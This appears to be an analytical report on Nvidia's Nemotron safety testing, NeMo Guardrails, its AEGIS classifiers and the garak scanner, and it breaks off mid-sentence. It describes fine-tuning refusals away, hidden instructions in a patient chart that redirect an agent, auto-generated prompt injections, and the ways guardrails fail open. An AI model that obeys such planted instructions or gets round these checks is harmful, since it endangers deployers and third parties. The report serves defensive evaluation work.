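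The October report includes two tests that Nvidia's own framework suggests for frontier hazards, TruthfulQA and MBPP, but Nvidia uses them as ordinary tests of ability. The base version of 3.5 Super scores 71.2% on TruthfulQA and 79.1% on MBPP, and the base version of Lightning scores 55.5% and 77.0%. Neither evaluation suite includes WMDP, the framework's test of weapons-related knowledge, although it is multiple-choice and would be one of the cheapest tests on the list to run.

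Nvidia also knows how to bring out a model's full ability, which is often the part of a dangerous-capability evaluation that takes the most work. Its June report gives Ultra a score of 44.4% on BrowseComp, which tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on the web. Its October report gives the same model 67.9%, using a new harness (the program that supplies an agent's tools and manages its memory). Nvidia notes that scores on this benchmark vary substantially with the search provider, the browsing tools and the number of steps. If a change of set-up can add more than 20 points to a web-research score, a quick test of whether a model can help with weapons could easily miss ability that a patient user would find.

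Extra attempts also raise scores. Nvidia had 3.5 Super attempt each task five times in parallel and then choose the attempt it judged best. This raised its score from 62.7% to 71.9% on Terminal-Bench, a test of work on a computer's command line, and from 24.6% to 34.5% on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks. An attacker can do the same, and can often choose more easily by testing whether each exploit works.

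For Ultra, Nvidia reserved two benchmarks, PinchBench and ProfBench, as "held-out generalization gates". It ran each only once, on the finished model, so that nobody could tune the model to the test. These gates measured only how useful the model was, but a dangerous-capability evaluation could use nearly the same procedure. Nvidia would pick a test of biological or cyber ability, keep it away from the training team, run it on the final weights and hold the release if the score exceeded a preset limit.

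### The safety subcard for Nano Omni

In Nano Omni's safety subcard, NVIDIA reports evaluating the model with AEGIS v2, garak, RTVLM and VLGuard, and with its own datasets on child safety and dehumanisation. AEGIS contains prompts in categories such as violence and criminal planning. RTVLM and VLGuard are similar tests for models that read images, where the harmful part of a request may be in the picture. These tests measure whether Nano Omni produces harmful content, and garak looks for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. A model could do well on all of them whatever its ability in biology or hacking.

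Unlike Nvidia's frontier framework, the subcard sets a pass mark. The model has to score at least 95% overall on an older, 13-category version of AEGIS, with no failures in the category for sexual content involving minors. Staff review every prompt and response on suicide and self-harm. Nvidia also runs the safety evaluations with the model's reasoning switched on and off, which is sensible because a model may behave differently when it answers without reasoning first.

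A model can score 95% overall and still have a serious weakness in one category. If the 13 categories had equal numbers of prompts, a model could fail about 65% of the prompts in one category, such as criminal planning, and still pass if it answered everything else safely (65% of one-thirteenth is 5% of the total). The rule for sexual content involving minors prevents this in that category, and Nvidia could prevent it in the others by setting a minimum score for each.

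The subcard doesn't give Nano Omni's own AEGIS score, so readers have to infer from the model's release that it passed. Nvidia reports usefulness much more precisely. In the Lightning card, for example, NVIDIA (2026) specifies which compressed version of the model its benchmark figures are for, and points to published recipes with the prompts and scoring settings.

Some of the other answers in Nano Omni's subcard lack detail. Nvidia writes that video safety benchmarks "are investigated", which could mean that staff ran the benchmarks or only that they looked for some. Nvidia also marks life-critical impact as "Not Applicable" while listing healthcare documents among the model's applications. That answer is reasonable if the documents are insurance forms, but less reasonable if they list a patient's medicines.

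### Why a refusal doesn't show a lack of ability

In a hypothetical evaluation, a tester asks two models 100 questions about producing a dangerous pathogen. Both refuse 98, so they get the same content-safety score. The tester then fine-tunes each model until it stops refusing and asks again. The first model answers 80 questions correctly, including ones about why a laboratory procedure keeps failing. The second model's answers sound equally confident, but only 15 are correct.

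Although the two models behaved equally well, one was much more dangerous than the other. For an open-weight model, the second round of questions matters more than the first, because anyone can do what the tester did.

Nvidia makes the first step even easier by publishing the base versions of Ultra, 3.5 Super and Lightning. These have had no safety post-training, so a user who starts from one has none to undo. The user still needs to turn the base model into a helpful assistant, but Nvidia helps with that too. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), it promised to release all the family's weights, over 10 trillion tokens of data and the training recipes. Someone could follow a recipe and leave out the safety examples. This would take a lot of computing power for the 550-billion-parameter Ultra, but far less for a 30-billion-parameter model.

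This kind of openness greatly benefits researchers, including those who study safety. It also means that Nvidia's refusal training mainly protects against casual misuse and accidents, and that testing the post-trained model alone covers only part of what Nvidia has released.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI faced the same problem in August 2025, when it released its open-weight gpt-oss models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to find out how dangerous gpt-oss could become in the hands of a skilled attacker. They called their method malicious fine-tuning. It went roughly as follows:

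1. They trained away the model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests.
2. For biology, they trained it further on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web.
3. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system.
4. They compared the resulting models with open and closed models on tests of frontier risk.

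Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold in both fields. It might have slightly increased what open models of the time could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

The argument depends on OpenAI's assessment of o3 and on the judgement that real attackers won't find a much better training method than OpenAI's researchers did. Outsiders can question both. The second seems fairly safe in the short run, since few attackers have comparable skills and computing power, but it weakens as methods improve and the weights stay in circulation. The malicious fine-tuning also covered only biology and cybersecurity, not autonomy or deception. Still, it gave OpenAI a measured worst case to consider before a release it couldn't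 reverse, and gave readers a method to criticise.

Nvidia's training results show why the fine-tuning matters. To build Ultra, Nvidia trained more than ten specialised versions of the model, which it calls teachers, and then distilled their skills into a single model. The web-search teacher scored 51.0% on BrowseComp, compared with 31.0% for the general model before distillation. The office-work teacher scored 49.5% on a test of professional tasks, compared with 28.9%. Each gained about 20 points from training on one kind of task. A group could train a hacking specialist the same way, and no one could tell from Nvidia's scores for the general model how good the specialist would be.

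So Nvidia has most of what it would need for a similar study: the training software, the environments for agents and staff who routinely specialise models. It already uses gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two models, to generate training examples and grade answers, so it could easily compare a maliciously fine-tuned Ultra with gpt-oss. Ultra is newer and several times larger, so it might well do better, and OpenAI's reassuring result would then not apply to it.

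### What safety post-training Nvidia reports

Nvidia discloses much more about how it trains models to behave safely than about how it tests them. For Ultra, it started with about 45,000 English safety examples used to train Nemotron 3 Super. It matched each prompt to a policy for how to respond, then generated answers that followed the policy, along with reasoning about the safety guidelines, and trained Ultra to imitate both.

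Nvidia then translated the examples into German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Italian and Chinese. To catch bad translations, it translated each one back into English and discarded it if the result's similarity to the original was below 0.8, which removed 10–15% of the examples in each language. Nvidia kept about 15,000 per language, for a total of roughly 135,000. The extra languages are worthwhile because a model that refuses a request in English may comply in Japanese. But the evaluation suite doesn't show how often Ultra refuses harmful requests in any of the seven languages.

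After this supervised stage, Ultra's reinforcement learning also covered safety, among many other subjects. Nvidia trained one of the specialised teachers to resist prompt injection. In an exercise, a user might ask an agent to summarise a patient's chart that contains a hidden sentence telling the agent to change the patient's record. Reading charts and changing records require different tools, and the agent fails if it uses the tool for changing records in the way the attacker wanted.

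Nvidia generated the attacks automatically by having Nemotron 3 Super rewrite each hidden instruction until the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano followed it, and kept only the attacks that succeeded. They cover unauthorised actions, changes to data, denial of service and data theft. A program can check the outcome reliably because it only has to look at which tools the agent called.

This is well-designed training for a real danger, but Nvidia doesn't give a success rate for the attacks in its account of the teacher. The table of results from distilling the teachers into Ultra has 11 benchmarks, and none measures resistance to hidden instructions. The check is also narrow, because it counts an agent as having resisted even if it calls the attacker's tool with slightly different details or leaks private data in its written answer. Since the attacks only had to work on Nano, a bigger model might resist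 nearly all of them and still be vulnerable to better ones.

For the 3.5 models, Nvidia largely reused Ultra's safety data and added examples on demographic biases and "dual-risk CBRNE content". CBRNE stands for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive, and "dual-risk" presumably means the material has both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, a swimming-pool attendant or a poisoner might ask how chlorine gas forms. In its description of the data, Nvidia doesn't specify how many examples it added or how the models should answer them, and the evaluation suite has no test that would show whether the new data worked.

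It is also unclear how well 3.5 Super resists hidden instructions. The teachers that Nvidia lists as distilled into this model cover agent work, reasoning, alignment, video and other visual skills, but none is specifically for safety. Nvidia trained the alignment teacher chiefly on human preferences, so "alignment" here mostly means that people like the model's conversation. Nvidia also used a frozen copy of 3.5 Super to keep the model from changing too much in areas without a teacher, so any resistance it had already learned may have survived.

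### The case for lighter testing

Nvidia could reasonably reply that a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations would be out of proportion for Nemotron. The usual argument is about marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what would have happened without it. If an attacker has a 5% chance of success with the best open model already available, and the same chance after Nvidia publishes another, the marginal risk is zero, even though the new model could help the attacker.

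The October results support this argument in the case of hacking. On Terminal-Bench, 3.5 Super scores 60.7%, below two models that Nvidia classes as open, GLM-5.3 Flash (82.7%) and Qwen3.8 Flash-Next (85.8%). A criminal who wants an agent to run commands on a computer therefore has better options. Testing also takes money and expert time, and the most informative biological studies follow people through weeks of laboratory work. That much spending would be hard to justify for the model in *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), which is small and meant for fast conversation.

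The argument is convincing for the smallest models but weaker for Ultra and Super, partly because the gap with other models depends heavily on the subject. On GPQA Diamond, 3.5 Super is only about 3 points behind Qwen3.8 Flash-Next and almost level with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Its 25-point deficit on command-line tasks is therefore a poor guide to how far it trails in biology.

Nvidia's models are also improving quickly. Four months after Ultra, 3.5 Super beat it on the hardest of three software-repair tests, 51.8% to 49.7%, with less than a quarter of the active parameters. On CritPt, a test of research-level physics, the score rose from 3.1% to 10.9%. Competitors are improving too, so Nvidia may stay behind them, but a model's rank doesn't determine whether it can guide a novice through making a weapon.

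An estimate of marginal risk is only as reliable as the measurement of the baseline risk. If Nvidia skips a test because other open models are stronger, and their developers skip it because Nvidia and others have already published something similar, nobody measures the risk. Small increases also compound. If each of 20 releases raises an attacker's chances by a relative 2%, those chances end up about 49% higher, even though every developer can truthfully call its own contribution minor.

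A model's speed can matter as much as its skill, because a faster model can give an attacker more attempts for the same money. In Nvidia's test of agent work, 3.5 Super produced 1.9 times as many tokens per GPU as Qwen3.8 Flash-Next. Suppose an attacker can afford 10 attempts at an exploit with a model that succeeds 15% of the time. The chance of at least one success is about 80%. With a weaker model that succeeds only 10% of the time but is 1.9 times as fast, the attacker gets 19 attempts for the same money, and the chance rises to about 86%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and need similar numbers of tokens, which is optimistic for the attacker, but it shows how comparing single-attempt scores can mislead.

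People also keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. In one mild example, Nvidia got a much higher BrowseComp score from Ultra four months after the first result, without changing the weights. A finding of low marginal risk in June may therefore be wrong by October, and Nvidia can't withdraw the model once it has been released.

The argument doesn't apply to some of the dangers of agents. An attacker can choose among open models, so adding a weaker one makes little difference. But a company that deploys a Nemotron agent is exposed if that agent follows a hidden instruction or exceeds its permissions, even though other models such as Kimi and Qwen are available. NVIDIA lists developers of AI agents among the intended users of Nemotron 3 Nano (NVIDIA, 2025) and Super (NVIDIA, 2026), and it recommends Ultra for "high-stakes analytical workloads".

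Nvidia could take a low-cost middle course by adopting G42's rule of running in-depth tests only when inexpensive benchmarks can't rule out a danger. It could apply the rule to the strongest model of each generation, tested with its refusals removed and a good set of tools. Nvidia could then rely on that result for the small Nemotron models, provided it hadn't given them special training in a dangerous field.

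### What Nvidia has announced about testing Nemotron 4

Nvidia's 1 December 2026 announcement of Nemotron 4 Super focuses mainly on the model's speed and its skill at coding and office work. The summary and model description don't mention any evaluation for biological, chemical or cyber risks, or any outside tester. Nvidia could run Model Risk Bench on the model before release, but the suite's reported topics don't include help with weapons.

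Product announcements normally leave out safety tests, and Nvidia still has time to run them and publish the results with the model. These tests will matter more if the model achieves the advertised "frontier accuracy", because the marginal-risk argument would then be much weaker.

The coalition helping to build Nemotron 4 has also gained new cybersecurity partners. Nvidia describes the coalition's contribution as data, expertise and domain intelligence, which suggests the partners will help make the model better at security work. Finding a flaw to fix takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. The partners would be well placed to test for that skill before release, but Nvidia hasn't said whether they will.

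## How NeMo Guardrails works and what tests of it show

Nvidia discloses little about what its language models could do if misused, but it publishes a lot of software for controlling them from outside. The main tool is NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit for applications built on language models. Nvidia released it in April 2023, according to the AI security company Robust Intelligence (2023). The toolkit sits between the user and the model and can block or change messages in either direction. It works without access to the model's weights, so developers can use it with other companies' closed models as well as with Nemotron.

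### The five kinds of rail

Each kind of rail acts at a different point in a conversation. The table is based on NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* and adds an invented example of each for a bank's assistant.

| Rail | When it acts | Typical uses | Example at a bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Before the model gets the message | Content safety, jailbreak detection, keeping to the subject | Block a threat against staff |
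| Retrieval | When the application fetches documents for the model | Filtering documents | Remove an internal memo |
| Dialog | During the conversation | Steering it along set paths | Refuse questions about other customers |
| Execution | When the model uses a tool | Checking what goes into the tool and what comes out | Stop a transfer above the daily limit |
| Output | After the model has written a reply | Filtering, fact-checking, removing sensitive data | Mask a card number |

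A jailbreak is an attempt to use prompts to bypass a model's safety training. Input and output rails are the most common types, and NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* says they can allow, alter or reject a message.

Execution rails matter more now that agents run commands and call other programs. NVIDIA also offers a way to check a coding agent's tool calls before the agent makes them. If a developer runs these checks separately from the model, they don't stop the agent by themselves, so the developer's software has to read the verdict and act on it.

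### How a dialog rail works

Developers write dialog rails in Colang, a language Nvidia designed as a mix of English and Python. A message pairs what somebody typed with a canonical form, a short standard paraphrase. For example, "Hi" and "Wassup?" both have the canonical form "express greeting". A flow is a sequence of messages, and can specify, for instance, that the assistant returns a greeting and then asks how the user is.

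NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide* describes three stages:

1. Matching. The toolkit compares the user's message with the developer's stored examples and picks the five closest. It shows these to the language model, which writes a canonical form for the new message.
2. Next step. If the developer has written a flow for that canonical form, the flow determines what happens next. Otherwise, the toolkit shows the model the five most relevant flows and asks it to predict a step.
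3. Reply. The toolkit uses the developer's prepared wording if there is any. If not, the model writes a reply that fits the chosen step.

The model can generate a canonical form that the developer never wrote, so the assistant can handle unexpected questions. But this also means a rule works only if the model classifies a message as falling under it.

### A request for someone else's balance

Suppose a bank defines a canonical form called "ask about another customer", with sample questions such as "What is my brother's balance?", and writes a flow that answers these questions with a fixed refusal. A customer then asks how much money her neighbour has.

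1. An input rail sends the question to a safety classifier, a model that only judges whether text is acceptable. The question is polite, so it may well pass.
2. The toolkit finds the five closest stored examples, which should include the one about the brother.
3. The main model reads them and labels the question "ask about another customer".
4. The bank's flow matches this label, so the next step is the refusal. The toolkit doesn't need to call the model.
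5. The bank has already written the refusal, so again there is no call.
6. An output rail checks the text, and the customer sees it.

The main model runs once, in step 3. In NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts*, a greeting that follows the same route takes one call to GPT-4o mini and 0.48 seconds. A question with no matching flow and no prepared answer takes three calls and 1.79 seconds. Only the last call, which takes 0.53 seconds, generates the reply.

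Refusing the nosy customer adds no calls to the main model, because an assistant without rails would also need one call to answer. A customer who asks an ordinary question that the bank didn't foresee waits for two extra calls, or about 1.3 seconds. The two safety checks add a little more time in both cases. Developers can shorten the wait by having the model do all three stages in a single call. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, the toolkit can instead use the canonical form of the closest example, which saves the first call.

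The rail can also fail without an attack. If a customer writes that she looks after her mother's finances and asks what is in the account, her message might be labelled as an ordinary balance question, and the assistant would then try to look up the balance. NVIDIA's *AI Runtime Security FAQ* therefore tells developers to keep authentication and authorisation in the application or service that owns the data. If the bank's systems give the assistant only the accounts that the signed-in customer may see, a mislabelled question exposes no other accounts, and the rail mainly serves to make the refusal quick and polite.

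### The experiments of 2023

*NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023), the toolkit's founding paper, tests several kinds of rail. All the models in it are now obsolete, so its scores are mostly of historical interest, but the pattern of errors is still useful. The paper first tests whether the toolkit can steer a conversation, using 231 questions from a banking set with 77 intents. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 chose the right next step 83% of the time with every available example stored, 73% with three examples per intent, and 63% with one.

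These results are consistent with *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024), which judges that the toolkit's effectiveness depends closely on how well it finds the nearest examples. They also suggest that a bank using this model would have misrouted about one question in six, even with plenty of examples. A more capable model wasn't necessarily better at the task. GPT-3.5 Turbo got only 45% of the next steps right because it tended to word the canonical forms in its own way. When the researchers accepted forms with a similar meaning, its score rose to 73%.

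Rebedea and colleagues tested the moderation rails on 100 harmful prompts and 100 helpful ones from datasets published by Anthropic. They chose the harmful prompts that human raters had scored as most successful at getting bad answers. Each rail was a yes-or-no question to a language model, such as whether a reply was legal, ethical and harmless.

| Model and rails | Harmful prompts blocked | Helpful prompts blocked |
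|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, no rails | 24% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003, input rail | 87% | 3% |
| text-davinci-003, input and output rails | 97% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, no rails | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, input and output rails | About 99% | 2% |

The rails made a large difference to the older model, which had little safety training of its own. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they stopped about six more harmful prompts and blocked two helpful ones. The sample is too small to measure the last result precisely. If one harmful prompt in 100 gets through, the true rate could easily be as high as 5%. The prompts also came from existing datasets, so nobody had written them to defeat these particular rails.

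The fact-checking rail uses a model to check whether a source text supports an answer. It was right 80% of the time on a set in which half the answers were unsupported, so guessing would have scored 50%. The hallucination rail has the model answer the same question several times and checks whether the answers agree, since invented facts tend to vary. Rebedea and colleagues tried it on 20 questions with false premises, including one about when an undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico was founded. GPT-3.5 Turbo avoided making up an answer to 13 of the questions by itself and to 19 with the rail.

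The full three-stage process took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as an ordinary call. Rebedea and colleagues advised developers to combine the toolkit with the model's own safety training and, where possible, not to rely on the toolkit alone for safety. They described their sample applications as demonstrations, not ready-made safety features.

### Nvidia's later test of three safeguards

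Nvidia has since replaced the yes-or-no questions with small specialised classifiers in its recommended set-ups. Nvidia's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* tests three of these classifiers with a chatbot that answers questions about a fictional employer and uses Meta's Llama 3.1 70B as its main model. Nvidia compiled the test set of 215 interactions itself. It recommends having a language model judge the answers and people check the difficult ones.

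| Safeguards | Average delay | Policy violations detected |
|---|---|---|
| None, only written instructions to the model | 0.91 seconds | 75.0% |
| Content safety | 1.29 seconds | 83.0% |
| Content safety and jailbreak detection | 1.36 seconds | 89.1% |
| Content safety, jailbreak detection and topic control | 1.44 seconds | 98.9% |

Without rails, nothing detects violations, so the 75% is presumably the share of cases the model handled properly on its own. If so, the safeguards reduced failures from 25% to about 1% and added roughly half a second of delay. Topic control, which keeps a chatbot to its permitted subjects, contributed the largest single gain. Keeping a chatbot off politics matters to the company using it, but has little to do with severe harm.

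Nvidia doesn't report how many acceptable questions the safeguards blocked. A filter that refused everything would detect 100% of violations, so the last column alone can't show that the full set of safeguards is the best choice. The result also covers only Llama, so it doesn't establish how well the same safeguards would work with a Nemotron model.

### The AEGIS data and the classifiers trained on it

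Nvidia needs many labeled examples of safe and unsafe conversations to train a classifier. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes Nvidia's main dataset of these, which has 34,248 samples. About half are single prompts, and the rest are prompts with replies. The researchers took the prompts from existing collections and generated many of the replies with Mistral-7B, an early model that often complied with harmful requests. They then had another model write 5,200 refusals, because Mistral had produced too few.

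Twelve annotators labelled the conversations, with at least three judgements on each, and agreed about 74% of the time. For replies to unsafe prompts, three language models then voted on whether the reply itself was harmful, since a refusal is safe even when the request is unsafe. Because the annotators disagreed about a quarter of the time, a classifier that disagrees with the official label may not be wrong, which limits what a test score can show.

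The taxonomy has 12 core categories: violence, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, criminal planning, weapons, drugs, suicide and self-harm, hate, privacy, harassment, threats and profanity. It also has an "other" category, and Ghosh and colleagues sorted annotators' entries there into nine more specific risks, such as malware, fraud and manipulation. Annotators could also mark unclear cases as "needs caution", so deployers can block or allow them depending on how cautious they want to be.

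None of these categories specifically covers biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A request for help with a pathogen could fall under criminal planning or illegal weapons, but a high overall score doesn't show that a classifier catches such requests. Nvidia has built several classifiers on this taxonomy, and its video models also use AEGIS.

- Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3 has 8 billion parameters. Nvidia trained it on 386,000 samples in nine languages, which it adapted to local cultures as well as translating. In *CultureGuard* (2025), Nvidia claims that it outperformed all other multilingual guard models on several tests.
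- Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B is half that size. It reasons about a message before judging it, and a deployer can give it a custom policy in plain language. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), Nvidia started from Google's Gemma 3 and trained it on reasoning from a Qwen model.
- Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator, from August 2026, also has 4 billion parameters and starts from Gemma 3. It reads images as well as text, covers 12 languages and can work with or without reasoning.

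Teaching a classifier to reason doesn't take much data, which helps companies that want to adapt a guard to their own rules. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), performance rose quickly between 1,000 and 2,500 training samples, and the gains became small beyond 5,000.

The three-safeguard test used two older 8-billion-parameter models, one for content safety and one for topic control. The test's jailbreak detector works from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text.

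### The scores of the newest classifier

Nvidia's latest published scores are for the Moderator. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, mostly use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that really are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful items that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

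A classifier with 90% precision and 80% recall, for example, has an F1 score of about 0.85. The table gives averages over several tests.

| Task | Moderator | Best rival | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with images | 0.81 | 0.68 | Gemma 3 4B |
| Prompts in text | 0.85 | 0.89 | Qwen3Guard |
| Replies in text | 0.83 | 0.86 | Qwen3Guard |
| Prompts in many languages | 0.854 | 0.853 | Qwen3Guard |
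| Replies in many languages | 0.847 | 0.817 | Qwen3Guard |
| Custom policies | 0.85 | 0.83 | Granite Guardian 3.3 |

The Moderator's clearest advantage is on images, where the best competing model on average is the ordinary Gemma model that Nvidia started from. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard does better on English-style text tests. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and present their model as a compromise that covers more situations.

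Qwen3Guard scores higher than the Moderator on the multilingual tests when those derived from Nvidia's own AEGIS data are left out. It averages 0.852 against 0.840 on the six remaining prompt tests, and scores 0.78 against 0.75 on PolyGuard, the only remaining test of replies. The Moderator's lead on replies therefore comes entirely from tests related to AEGIS, and chiefly from a culturally adapted version on which it scores 0.95 against 0.84. Nvidia also trained the Moderator on data that follows the AEGIS taxonomy, so it had learned roughly the same distinction between safe and unsafe that those tests use. That is an advantage for users who agree with Nvidia's categories, but it makes the comparison with Qwen3Guard less fair.

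Reasoning doesn't reliably help either. It raised the F1 score from 0.72 to 0.83 under a custom policy for a video game company, but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 under one for a film company. Singh and colleagues recommend the faster mode without reasoning for ordinary use, and reasoning for audits that require an explanation.

All of these figures come from Nvidia, even where other organisations designed the tests. Outside researchers have worked with Nvidia's earlier classifiers. *DynaGuard* (2025) includes a version of the AEGIS prompt for Nvidia's NemoGuard model, with an added "Policy Violations" category. This was presumably meant to let a model with fixed categories flag breaches of other rules, and a different prompt might have given NemoGuard a different score. *GuardReasoner-Omni* covers the 8-billion-parameter Safety Guard and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model. Both papers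 came out before the Moderator, so neither can confirm its results. Nvidia's tables also omit its own Safety Guard, so existing users of that model can't use them to compare it with the Moderator.

### False refusals, languages and cost

The Moderator wrongly flagged an average of 3.0% of images across three harmless sets, slightly more than the 2.6% for Meta's Llama Guard 4. It flagged only 0.1% of school diagrams but 6% of the items in DocVQA, a collection of questions about forms and other documents. Llama Guard 4 flagged 1.5% of the DocVQA items. Singh and colleagues suggest that the Moderator's rate is higher for documents because they resemble private information.

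If the bank's customers upload 10,000 documents a day and 10 are harmful, a 6% error rate would block about 600 harmless documents to catch at most 10 harmful ones. The bank could send flagged documents to its staff instead of refusing them, but it would have to pay people to read them. Nvidia's FAQ rightly warns that no single false-positive rate applies to every deployment, and recommends testing with both attacks and legitimate requests.

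The Moderator's language coverage is good but uneven. On PolyGuard, its F1 score for prompts is 0.846 in English and 0.781 in Thai. It also did reasonably well in Russian and Vietnamese, which were not among its 12 training languages. On XSafety, another multilingual test, it caught only 56% of the harmful prompts, although the competing systems tested did worse.

Speed is now a smaller obstacle than in 2023. Nvidia's Kari Briski told VentureBeat that people first used larger language models as guards. The Moderator takes 76 milliseconds to check an image and a message, and about 33 milliseconds for text with a custom policy. Those times are for one request at a time on an H100, a powerful data-centre GPU. A busy service would have to add hardware or accept longer waits, and an agent that makes 50 tool calls needs far more checks than a chatbot that gives one answer.

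A rail can also fail because of the software around it. When a chatbot displays its reply word by word, a developer can choose to show each piece before the output rail has checked it, which is faster but may let the user read harmful text before the rail stops the rest. If a classifier is unavailable, some integrations block the message and others let it through. Until version 0.24.0, the toolkit could treat an unreadable content-safety verdict as a pass, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. The next version added a fix that let it read the Moderator's verdicts. A classifier's score in a paper therefore doesn't guarantee how it will perform in a product, and developers need to test the whole system, including what happens when part of it fails.

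Determined attackers do get past filters of this kind, and Nvidia itself says that no single rail guarantees protection against every adversarial prompt.

### Does publishing a guardrail meet a developer's duty?

Nvidia leaves much of the responsibility for safety to the companies that deploy models. According to its FAQ, they are responsible for choosing policies, checking users' identities, deciding what happens when a guard fails and testing everything before launch. Singh and colleagues likewise tell those who use the Moderator to audit it against their own rules and users. Nvidia also describes trustworthy AI as a shared responsibility in one of its model cards.

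There is a good case for this division. A crime-novel publisher needs its assistant to discuss murder, while a maker of children's homework software doesn't, and Nvidia can't build both rules into the same weights. The deployer can also change a rail the same day something goes wrong, whereas changing the model's own behaviour takes new training. Nvidia gives away the toolkit, the AEGIS data and the classifiers, which can make competitors' models safer too. For a well-meaning small company with no safety team, these resources are probably more useful than another page in a model card.

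The argument depends on the deployer wanting the rails, but someone who downloads Nemotron 3 Ultra to commit fraud is both the user and the deployer, and can leave them out. The people most at risk are third parties who had no say in the model or its safeguards, and sharing responsibility between Nvidia and the fraudster does not help them.

Deployers also can't do all of the safety work themselves. A bank can test whether its assistant reveals account balances, but it has neither the experts nor a reason to run dangerous-capability evaluations on the underlying model. If Nvidia leaves those evaluations to thousands of deployers, each can reasonably assume that they are someone else's responsibility.

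A model developer trains its product to give advice, unlike the maker of a general-purpose tool such as a computer, whom we don't expect to prevent fraud. By signing frontier safety pledges, Nvidia has already accepted that developers have duties of their own. Rebedea and colleagues' advice to combine rails with training inside the model also supports giving developers such duties, since only the developer, or someone with the skill to retrain the model, can do that training.

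Nvidia can meet a large part of its duty to honest deployers through NeMo Guardrails, especially if it publishes false-refusal rates and tests the guardrails with its own models. Guardrails can't replace testing a model without them before release.

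## The garak vulnerability scanner and Nvidia's AI red team

Nvidia's main published tool for testing a model before release is garak, a free program that sends a model adversarial prompts and counts how often it misbehaves. Nvidia also has an AI red team, a group of employees who attack AI systems to find weaknesses. Nvidia publishes garak's code and much of the team's advice, but hardly any test results for its own models.

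### How a scan works

The name garak stands for Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit. In *garak*, Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) compare the tool to Nmap, which maps a computer network by sending out packets and analysing the responses. Their paper links to code in Leon Derczynski's own GitHub account. The code is now in Nvidia's account, so garak probably began as his project and later became the company's. Derczynski works at Nvidia and is also a professor at ITU Copenhagen. According to NVIDIA's *Leon Derczynski*, he runs garak with the NeMo Guardrails team. Volunteers outside Nvidia also contribute.

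| Part | Function |
|---|---|
| Generator | Passes prompts to the model and returns its replies |
| Probe | Supplies prompts that aim at one kind of weakness |
| Buff (optional) | Varies the prompts, for example by paraphrasing or translating them |
| Detector | Classifies each reply as a failure or a pass |
| Harness | Selects the probes and sends the replies to the right detectors |

The generator can connect to a model on the user's computer, an online service or a complete chatbot, so a developer can scan a model with and without guardrails and compare the results.

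One probe tests whether a model recommends software packages that don't exist. This is a security problem because an attacker can register the invented name and publish malware under it. A scan for it goes roughly like this:

1. The probe supplies requests for help with programming tasks.
2. The generator sends each request to the model several times. A model's replies vary, and garak's *FAQ* warns that a single test isn't very informative.
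3. The detector finds the package names in each reply and looks them up in PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages.
4. If a name isn't there, garak records the attempt as a failure.
5. At the end, garak produces a complete log, a separate log of the failures and a summary that opens in a web browser.

Other probes cover jailbreaks, prompt injection, leaks of training data or conversations, toxic text, false claims and requests for malware. Most probes in the 2024 version work through a fixed list of prompts. An exception is the attack generator, a second language model that converses with the target and adapts to its replies. Derczynski and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model for this on conversations in which people had got a chatbot to fail. It drew toxic replies from all seven models they tried, from 1.0% of replies for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B. Each model gave about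 100 replies, so small differences, such as GPT-4's 2.9% against GPT-3.5's 1.0%, could easily be due to chance.

### From failures to a failure rate

If garak makes 1,000 attempts with one probe and the model fails 30, the failure rate is 3%, but another 1,000 attempts would probably give a slightly different rate. A standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.1% to 4.3%. garak calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the recorded results and measuring how much the rate varies. That would give nearly the same range here.

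The interval helps a developer compare versions. If the next version fails 25 times, the difference could well be luck, but if it fails 10 times, the model has almost certainly improved on this probe.

This calculation treats the 1,000 attempts as independent, which they may not be. If the probe has 200 prompts and garak sends each one five times, a prompt that works once will often work again. In the extreme case, six prompts succeed every time and the rest always fail, so the scan contains only 200 independent observations and the interval widens to about 1.4% to 6.4%.

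Detector errors can matter even more. The next table assumes that the model really did fail 30 times in 1,000.

| Detector | Failures found | False alarms | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 30 | 0 | 3.0% |
| Misses half of the failures | 15 | 0 | 1.5% |
| Finds 90% of failures, flags 5% of safe replies | 27 | 49 | 7.6% |

The third detector's reported failure rate of 7.6% is two and a half times the true rate. Safe replies outnumber failures by 32 to 1, so even a small error rate on safe replies produces more false alarms than there are failures. The ordinary confidence interval runs from about 6.1% to 9.4% and doesn't include the true rate. Running more prompts would narrow the interval but wouldn't correct the error.

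A developer who knows the detector's error rates can correct the result:

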